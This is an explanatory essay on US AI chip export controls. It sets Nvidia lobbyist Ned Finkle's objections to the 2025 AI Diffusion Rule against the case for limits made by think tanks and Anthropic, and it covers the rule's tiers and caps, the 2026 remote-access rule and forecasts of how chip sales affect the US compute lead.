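# Ned Finkle's case against US chip export controls and the case for them

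## Who Ned Finkle is, and the chip rule he opposed

Ned Finkle is an executive and lobbyist at Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors behind today's large AI models. In January 2025, as its vice president of government affairs, he publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. The rule would have limited how many AI chips (processors built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100) most countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but the debate over export limits continues. Finkle's side argues that limits on sales abroad weaken American technology, while his opponents argue that compute, the total computing power available for AI, matters too much to military power and safety for the United States to sell it without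 limits.

Finkle later took the title of vice president of external affairs, according to *Ned Finkle*, a short profile on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He is a listed member of the AI Governance Forum at CNAS, a Washington think tank, although its researchers have made much of the case for the controls he opposes. He is also a registered lobbyist. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counted him among Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists in 2025 and listed his subjects as AI policy and semiconductor manufacturing. It put Nvidia's in-house lobbying spending for that year at $3.46 million, more than half of it in the third quarter.

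Finkle spoke for Nvidia, and people often confuse his words with those of others at the company. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* quoted the January statement, including its complaint about a "regulatory morass", but attributed it to Nvidia without naming him. Many of the arguments now associated with the company came later from Jensen Huang. Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026.

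An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before selling or transferring a product abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these controls for AI chips and imposed its first broad controls on chips for China in October 2022. The aim, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), was to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The uses the Biden administration feared, listed in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. In October 2023 BIS closed loopholes with a package of rules summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More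 Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023 the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, including their subsidiaries in third countries, a point BIS had to repeat in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Third countries' own companies could still buy chips legally and then either pass them on to a Chinese buyer, which is called diversion, or keep them and rent out their computing power, which is called remote access.

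### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register two days later as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any destination, but relaxed this requirement much more for some countries than for others. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, sets out the countries in three tiers.

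Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company located and headquartered in Tier 1 could buy the chips without a licence. This was close to the "no restrictions" the White House described, but the buyer still had to certify that it would not, without permission, pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

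Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any sale to them, or to a company headquartered in one of them, wherever it operated. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and EU members such as Poland and Portugal.

The limits applied to Tier 2. BIS's regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, states them only in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The White House gave the limits as chip counts.

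| What a Tier 2 buyer or country could have | Limit in the rule (TPP) | White House equivalent (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One country whose government signed an arrangement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved "national" company, in one country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

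Each row works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, the rating of an H100, so the official chip counts are sound. A country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer of them.

The White House said that orders of up to about 1,700 chips would need no licence, which suggested that a buyer could place one such order after another. Under the regulation, the allowance was a yearly total for each buyer across all suppliers. Those chips did not count towards the country cap, which applied only to the total BIS licensed from 2025 on. BIS would presume approval for licence applications below the cap and refuse those above it.

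Larger buyers could ask BIS for one of two kinds of approved status. "Universal" status was open to companies headquartered in Tier 1, such as the big American cloud providers. It had no TPP limit, but a company could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The regulation therefore required at least 75 percent to stay in Tier 1. The White House mentioned only the 7 percent limit, and Tom's Hardware concluded that the requirement was 93 percent.

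Companies from Tier 1 or Tier 2 could obtain "National" status one country at a time, with a chip limit that rose each quarter until it reached the 320,000 in the table. Each company had to meet American federal security standards for its data centres, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, and report its customers to BIS. For data centres in Tier 2, the regulation also called for an arrangement between the local government and Washington.

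A cloud company headquartered in Brazil that wanted H100-class chips in mid-2025 could have bought about 1,700 that year without a licence. An order for 10,000 would have come to 158,000,000 TPP, a fifth of Brazil's three-year cap, and BIS would have presumed approval as long as other Brazilian buyers had left enough room under the cap. An order for 60,000, or 948,000,000 TPP, would have exceeded the cap even if nobody else in Brazil had bought any chips. To place that order, the company would have needed either Brazil's government to sign an arrangement that doubled the cap, or national status for itself, whose ceiling of 949,500,000 TPP for the second quarter of 2025 would just have covered the order. The rule would hardly have affected a university that wanted a few hundred chips, but a company that wanted to build at the scale of the American cloud providers would have needed Washington's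 approval and probably its own government's help.

BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, which had never needed a licence of this kind. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The control covered closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Perkins Coie put that at roughly double the training of the most advanced models of the day, so the control covered no model that existed when BIS wrote it. Sending such weights to any other country would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside Tier 1 and an exception for Tier 1 companies that stored the weights securely. BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the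 best open-weight model. Models trained abroad on American-controlled chips fell under the same rules.

The rule took effect on the day of its release, but BIS gave companies 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply. They had a full year to meet the data-centre security requirements. The delay left the next administration to decide whether to enforce the caps.

### From May 2025 to November 2026

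*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (Morrison Foerster, 2025) reports that in May 2025, days before the compliance deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the AI diffusion rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it. Industry and partner governments had protested, and one of the reasons BIS gave was diplomatic. The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Until then the rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some only put older BIS guidance into law.

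Policy on sales to China itself was separate and less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and sales stopped. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a larger change in January 2026, when it opened the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed, if the buyer is in China or Macau. The seller has to show that American customers will not wait longer as a result. It may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States,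 and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, arguing that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Finkle's employer had been making much the same argument. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in third countries, so a Chinese firm could now apply for H200s on better terms for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

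The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds companies at once while BIS takes comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI.

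The new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster found that two parts of the old rule remain. Manufacturers can still use an exception to move chips between countries during production, and the provision that brings foreign-made chips under American law when their makers rely on American technology still applies worldwide.

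BIS has replaced the tiers with a list of five countries where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced AI chips there now requires a licence, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Brazilian cloud company from the earlier example would again need a licence for its 10,000 chips, while an American competitor building next door would not. BIS has also restored pre-2025 licence requirements for several older groups of countries it considers risky.

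The other main change concerns remote access. Until November, an overseas data centre could generally rent computing power to a Chinese company even if shipping the chips to that company would have required a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing was not an export. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Data centres that operate as one linked system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users.

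BIS's January rule gives the H200 only as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP, so 12,000,000 TPP is more than 571 H200s. The number is probably nearer 760, because the H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, and so about the same 15,800 TPP. The threshold is low compared with the Diffusion Rule's allowance, which would have let any one Tier 2 buyer import more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence. But that allowance was never open to Chinese companies, and the new threshold applies only to the computing power they rent. Data centres already above the threshold when BIS published it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers.

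## The case Finkle and Nvidia made against the rule

Finkle first attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in a press statement on 9 January 2025, when outsiders knew the rule only from leaks. He attacked it again in a post on Nvidia's blog on 13 January, the day BIS released the rule.

Finkle's press statement followed a Bloomberg story about the coming caps, and The Edge Malaysia carried Bloomberg's report of it. Finkle said an "extreme 'country cap' policy" would affect mainstream computers around the world and do nothing for national security, while "pushing the world to alternative technologies". He accused the White House of controlling everyday data-centre computers, and technology already in gaming PCs, under the guise of an anti-China move. He also asked President Biden "to not pre-empt incoming President Trump" with a policy that would harm the economy and "play into the hands of US adversaries".

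The blog post, which Nvidia published under Finkle's name, is longer and more political. Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI. He called the new rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" and "sweeping overreach" that "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He wrote that the rule would control technology worldwide, including technology already common in gaming PCs and consumer hardware. America wins, he argued, through innovation and competition, and "by sharing our technologies with the world". The post does not name the three tiers or Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. It does not mention allies, and its only reference to China is the phrase "anti-China".

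Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, called the post unusually blunt for a company that had often left policy arguments to trade associations. Nvidia spent just $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023.

Finkle's complaint about secrecy is about half right. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, also complained that the government had held no formal consultation. But the companies knew enough to fight the rule before it came out. Dangor (2025), in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return*, cites a New York Times report that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it without success. An Oracle executive had been blogging about it since 19 December, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*,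 an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration also did without legislative review. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip prior notice and comment for the replacement.

### Why foreign sales would protect the American lead

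Finkle's statements contain a short version of an argument that Nvidia and Jensen Huang later expanded. The full version is roughly that when Nvidia sells chips abroad, programmers there learn its software tools and write their code for them. Moving that code to another company's chips takes work, so a large base of developers makes American hardware more attractive to the next buyer. The revenue also helps pay for the next generation of chips. If Washington caps sales, customers who can't buy American chips will look for computing power elsewhere, and whoever supplies it will gain the revenue and, in time, the developers.

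Finkle wrote that leadership in "computing and software ecosystems" had been a cornerstone of American influence for decades, and he warned that caps would send buyers to other technologies. He did not discuss developers or research budgets in his blog post, and he did not identify the rival who would benefit.

In spring 2025 Huang spoke at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of business leaders and lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules* reports that he called Huawei "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world". He also said that China was "right behind us" and that Washington should help American AI technology spread faster. The same article reports Nvidia's position that the Diffusion Rule's limits on American exports would help competing Chinese hardware, software and standards to spread.

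Huang's best-known remark on export controls was about the controls on China that began in 2022, not the tiers, which the Commerce Department had abandoned the week before he spoke. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taipei in May 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. He thought the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and the government support to develop faster. He also stressed the importance of keeping China's developers on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology". Finkle had been defending sales to the rest of the world, so someone could easily accept his argument about Poland or Brazil while rejecting Huang's about China.

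The argument depends on whether buyers whom Washington refuses can find a good substitute. CSIS thought they could not, at least in the short term, because it judged Huawei to be one to two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. But the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that buyers who could not get enough American chips would take alternatives "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure". Its evidence was thin. It cited Alibaba's push to sell cloud services abroad and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt, which Huawei had announced in May 2024, long before the country caps were publicly known. These examples show that Chinese companies compete for foreign customers, but not that a cap would move many customers over to them. BIS never enforced the caps, so this was never tested.

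Nvidia had a large financial stake in the rule. Goldman put its share of the market for graphics processing units, the type of chip behind most AI, at over 80 percent. Dangor, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and got 17 percent of its revenue from China. The Diffusion Rule hardly affected the Chinese business, because earlier controls already limited Nvidia to selling weaker chips there, but it threatened growth elsewhere. CSIS put the price of 50,000 H100s, the basic three-year cap for a Tier 2 country, at roughly $1.25 billion, while Nvidia's partnership with a single Malaysian conglomerate, YTL, was worth $4.3 billion. (The partnership would not have spent all of that on chips, and companies with approved status could have exceeded the cap.) Nvidia's financial stake doesn't make its argument wrong, but it does mean the company would probably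 have opposed the rule whatever its effect on American leadership.

Nvidia now talks much more about security than it did in January 2025, when Finkle dismissed worldwide controls as useless for that purpose. In November 2026 reports appeared of Huang's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang lost his post as chief executive and regained it 12 days later with President Trump's backing (Jungco, 2026, *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO*). On 30 November, with Huang due before Congress, Nvidia announced larger compliance programmes to strengthen oversight of how customers worldwide buy, deploy and access its technology. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026)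 describes a new chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, and a national security team that will assess the risks of Nvidia's products and customers.

### Would the rule have controlled gaming PCs?

Finkle made the gaming-PC claim in both statements, and it can mean two things. One is that AI chips and gaming cards share a technology, which is true because Nvidia's AI chips grew out of the graphics processors it made for games. But this has little bearing on the rule, which controlled chips by their performance. The other, more serious meaning is that the rule would have restricted gaming hardware itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association said this explicitly, writing that the quotas covered a vast array of mainstream products, "for both data center and consumer products", whatever the buyer's purpose and however small the installation.

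For a gaming chip, the licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800. Nearly all gaming cards fell below that line. Nvidia's fastest at the time, the GeForce RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so some expensive gaming PCs did contain a chip above the threshold.

Finkle's phrase "technology that is already in gaming PCs" was accurate, but exemptions made the rule's reach far narrower than it suggested. American export rules already had a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Even without it, the yearly allowance of 26,900,000 TPP would have let one buyer in a Tier 2 country import around 5,000 RTX 4090s without a licence. A wholesaler supplying a whole country's shops might have needed more, and would then have had to rely on the exception, but someone buying a gaming PC would not have noticed the rule.

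He had a better case on "mainstream" data-centre computers, and it would have grown stronger over time because the limits were fixed and chips get faster. Some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association had seen the TPP of their products nearly quadruple in two years and expected it to double or triple again. CSIS calculated that a cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, and that the allowance of 1,700 H100s would cover fewer than 500 GB300s. An amount that looked generous in 2025 could have been an ordinary company's order by 2027 unless BIS raised the limits.

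### Allies in Tier 2

Finkle's blog post left out the objection that mattered most to the government, which was the rule's treatment of friendly countries. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

India and Israel complained about their exclusion from Tier 1, the favoured group, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security efforts after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to resent their exclusion "bitterly". The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2, though the Tier 1 list puts the number at 19 of the alliance's 32 members, still a majority. China's foreign ministry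 took the opportunity to accuse Washington of trying to deprive developing countries of their right to technological progress, Dangor reports.

The association also had practical objections, which are harder to dismiss as lobbying. India and Luxembourg would have had the same cap. One large cloud company could have used up a country's whole quota, so every supplier had a reason to apply early and ask for more than it needed. A separate BIS rule from the same week applied the controls to unfinished chips, and the association calculated that the same silicon would count against national caps repeatedly as it moved between factories. A country with a large chip-packaging industry could therefore have exceeded its cap without building any data centres.

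CSIS was more worried about the long run. It thought a group of Tier 2 countries might take a "Third Way" and together build mid-level AI technologies good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. Most people assumed that these countries would either try to get into Tier 1 or drift towards China. The rule encouraged a Third Way by exempting open-weight models, which gave Tier 2 developers a reason to publish their weights, and China was already the leading contributor to open models. CSIS also rejected the reply that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI, since forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

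The case for including friendly countries starts with the criteria for Tier 1, which BIS reserved for places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. CSIS inferred that a loyal ally could still be excluded if its export enforcement was weak. Covering the whole world also addressed the risk that regional controls would push smuggling elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment says Washington put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because chips were leaking from there to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Controls on Southeast Asia alone would probably move it again, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America". A worldwide cap was meant to leave fewer spare chips anywhere. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the aim as a balance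 between keeping the frontier of AI in America and its close allies and letting everyone else have the hardware they needed.

Defenders could add that the rule changed less than critics suggested. According to the SemiAnalysis figures that CSIS used, the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than the 75 percent that the rule required the big cloud companies to keep there. Some Tier 2 countries also stood to gain, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every chip and under the new rule could have placed small orders without one.

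Malaysia complicates the argument for both sides. CSIS expected it to lose more from the caps than any other country, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was due to lease 628 of those megawatts, nearly a fifth, so the growth that the caps would have damaged was partly a way for a Chinese company to get computing power outside China.

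The Carnegie Endowment wanted to keep the tiers but change which countries were in them. It would have moved Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the entire EU into the favoured group, because it saw little risk of smuggling there, and given India a higher cap. Other countries would have had a clear route to promotion, which the Biden rule never offered. It would also have dropped the 7 percent limit on what a big cloud company could place in any one Tier 2 country. But it wanted a stricter rule than Biden's on small orders. It proposed cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100s to about 300, then doubling it each year for three years, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect 1,700 chips through each. It doubted that individual deals could replace a general framework, because Washington had few officials to negotiate dozens of them.

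This seems to me the better reading of the allies dispute, though it does not dispose of the whole objection.

Poland's place in Tier 2 was a mistake that BIS could have corrected without giving up the tiers. India and Malaysia were different, because any cap tight enough to limit diversion would also have limited their ambitions.

### The five countries named in November 2026

The replacement rule has revived the same dispute on a smaller scale. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology", which is close to what Finkle had asked for. But Thailand, one of the five countries it lists as diversion risks, is a US treaty ally.

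The Southeast Asian governments have mostly promised to cooperate. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Its minister Josephine Teo said that her government was talking to American officials about the rule and still investigating Megaspeed, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026). Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that her country did not want to be a transshipment hub for goods bound for China and would look more closely at data centres. Ang reports that Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment.

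CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia told its data centres to comply, although the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and analysts warned that tighter scrutiny could slow the sector. None of these responses included a threat to buy Chinese chips instead, but they came within days of the announcement, and the drift CSIS warned about would take years.

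Brazil has more reason to be surprised. Its government was still assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for grouping the country with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. It suggests the reason may be the data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém.

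## The case for limiting chip exports

Supporters of export controls share Finkle's aim of keeping America ahead in AI, but they think the lead depends mostly on compute. If they are right, every sale of an advanced American chip to a rival reduces that lead, whatever software the rival runs on it.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, bases its version of the argument on scaling laws in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Scaling laws are the observed patterns by which a model improves as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. The compute used in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales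 to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, so a chip shortage limits how many ideas a company can test as well as the size of the models it can train.

China has most of the other ingredients for AI, including engineers, electricity and the public internet as training data. Ideas also spread quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. Janet Egan, who helps run the technology programme at CNAS, uses that example in the think tank's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) to argue that governments can't do much to contain know-how. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. American companies design the best ones, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them.

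Better software weakens the argument somewhat. Egan's report cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 16 months without buying another chip. Export limits therefore delay a rival rather than stop it. Egan still expects the side with more compute to stay ahead, because it can apply the same improvements to more chips.

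How much a delay matters depends on what happens during it. Anthropic predicted in April 2025 that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and that the first country to build it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". If so, a 16-month lead could matter enormously. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, as most technologies have, such a lead is useful but much less decisive.

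### Two forecasts of what exports would do

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to quantify the argument in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied the B30A, a chip Nvidia was reportedly planning for the Chinese market. The B30A would have had one processor die and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as the B300, the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would have had half the B300's performance at about half the price.

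Suppose, in round numbers, that a B300 costs $50,000 and a B30A costs $25,000. A company with $50 million can buy 1,000 B300s or 2,000 B30As and get the same total compute. Adamson and colleagues estimated that networking would cost twice as much for the B30As, because there are more chips to connect, while servers would cost 10 percent more and energy 20 percent less. Servers account for 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent, so the B30A cluster would cost about 24 percent more overall. The Chinese government could easily cover that, so limiting only how powerful each chip may be does little to constrain a buyer who can order twice as many.

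The study then modelled nine scenarios for 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000, and that American buyers would get three quarters of the American companies' chips that did not go to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get about 5.17 million and China 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1. The other scenarios vary how many chips China gets and whether manufacturers can expand production to meet the extra demand.

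| Scenario for 2026 | China's share of US AI chip revenue | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 0% | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Exports banned, some smuggling | about 4% | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| "Conservative" exports | 14–16% | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| "Baseline" exports | 22–28% | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| "Aggressive" exports | 31–45% | 1.6 to 1 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

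In the conservative scenarios, Chinese demand is assumed to be 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the baseline scenarios, Chinese companies stockpile chips, and demand is 45 percent. China ends up ahead only if every big American chip company sells there, including Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips.

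These ratios compare the compute each country would gain in 2026, not the total it owns. By an estimate the study cites, America's existing advantage in AI supercomputers was only about fivefold. The 31 to 1 figure, which got most of the attention, also depends on a ban that nobody evades. It is sensitive to assumptions about Chinese production because it divides by a very small number. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, it would fall to about 15 to 1, while the 4.0 would only fall to about 3.5. The fairer starting point for measuring the damage from exports is roughly 12 to 1, the ratio under a ban with smuggling, and the drop from there is still large.

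In November 2025, President Trump decided against selling Blackwell chips to China, and attention moved to the H200, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reuses the nine scenarios with some changes. A training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of Blackwells, so the same money buys China about 70 percent as much compute. The study also assumes that China would keep smuggling some Blackwells.

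The results depend on whether American developers use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while the H200 cannot go below 8 bits. If American developers stayed with 8 bits, the US advantage would be 21 to 1 with no exports or smuggling, and between 4.0 and about 1.3 to 1 with unlimited H200 sales. If they learned to use 4 bits at scale, it would be 49 to 1 without exports and between 6.7 and 2.1 to 1 with them. Selling H200s was a smaller concession than selling B30As, but in IFP's model it still removed most of the advantage.

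### How 2026 compared with the forecasts

Both studies were forecasts, and 2026 has turned out closest to the scenario of a ban with smuggling, in which the ratio was 11 or 12 to 1. The January 2026 rule set a limit of 21,000 TPP, which excluded the B30A, at an estimated 30,000. H200 sales were legal but small. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put at $115.8 billion. By contrast, IFP's conservative scenarios had Nvidia earning 22 to 26 percent of its revenue in China. At 2025 prices of $40,000 to $55,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 H200s.

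The true ratio may well be lower than 11 to 1. IFP guessed the amount of smuggling from 2024 figures, and its model leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The US government had been willing to allow far more sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that the January rule would have let China buy almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make that year. But Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the Chinese government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Adamson and colleagues had expected any such restrictions to be short-lived, because China could not meet its own demand. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt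 was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

IFP's work holds up better as a warning about unlimited sales than as a prediction of what China would buy. Phillips-Robins's forecast was closer. He argued in December 2025 that the number of chips sold mattered more than the decision to allow sales, and that both governments would probably slow the sales down. He thought a couple of hundred thousand H200s would leave America's advantage largely intact, and that many would replace chips Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. He worried more about allies. The Netherlands and Japan had accepted costs to keep chipmaking technology from China, and might wonder why they should continue while Nvidia sold H200s there.

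One part of the case for limits grew stronger during the year. CNAS reported in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become "a binding constraint" on new data centres, so the table's fixed-supply column is now the more realistic one. IFP calculated in 2026 that, if memory makers can't raise output at all, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, since both need the same kind of memory. The shortage also weakens Nvidia's argument that foreign revenue pays for the next generation of chips, because Nvidia can sell the same capacity to other buyers. It forecast about $130 billion of revenue for the following quarter without counting on any licensed Hopper sales to China.

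### What the supporters wanted from the Diffusion Rule

Anthropic took the hardest line. In its comment to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025, it asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule, and not to pause it during revisions, because it expected Chinese companies to use the time to stockpile chips. It wanted to lower the number of H100s that a Tier 2 buyer could import without a licence from 1,700, which it valued at about $40 million. It proposed letting countries with good data-centre security move up a tier, and requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic also made an industrial argument that had little to do with China, warning that without caps, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad, as had happened with solar panels and batteries.

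Anthropic had a commercial interest in limiting exports. It competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and it said American labs could not get enough chips, so limits on foreign buyers might have left more for Anthropic. It also had less reason than most to worry about Nvidia's sales, since it does most of its training on Amazon and Google chips.

In May 2025, Nvidia publicly responded to the claim in Anthropic's comment that smugglers had hidden processors in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Its spokesperson said American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. The mockery was partly fair. According to the news story Anthropic cited, the woman with the baby bump was carrying ordinary Intel desktop processors. Another of Anthropic's examples, 53,000 chips worth $12 million, works out to about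 $226 a chip, far too cheap for AI chips. But Anthropic also cited a $390 million case in Singapore involving servers with Nvidia chips, which is much harder to dismiss.

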